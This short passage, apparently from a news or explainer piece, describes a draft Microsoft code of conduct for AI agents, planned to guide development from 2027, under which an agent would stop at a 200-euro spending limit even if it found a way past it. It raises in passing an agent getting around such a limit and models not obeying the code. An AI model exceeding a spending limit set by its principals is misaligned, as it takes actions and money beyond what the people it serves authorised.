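An agent that followed this code would be much easier to authorize, since it would stop at 200 euros even if it found a way past the limit. But Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. Even a model trained on the final version might not always obey it.
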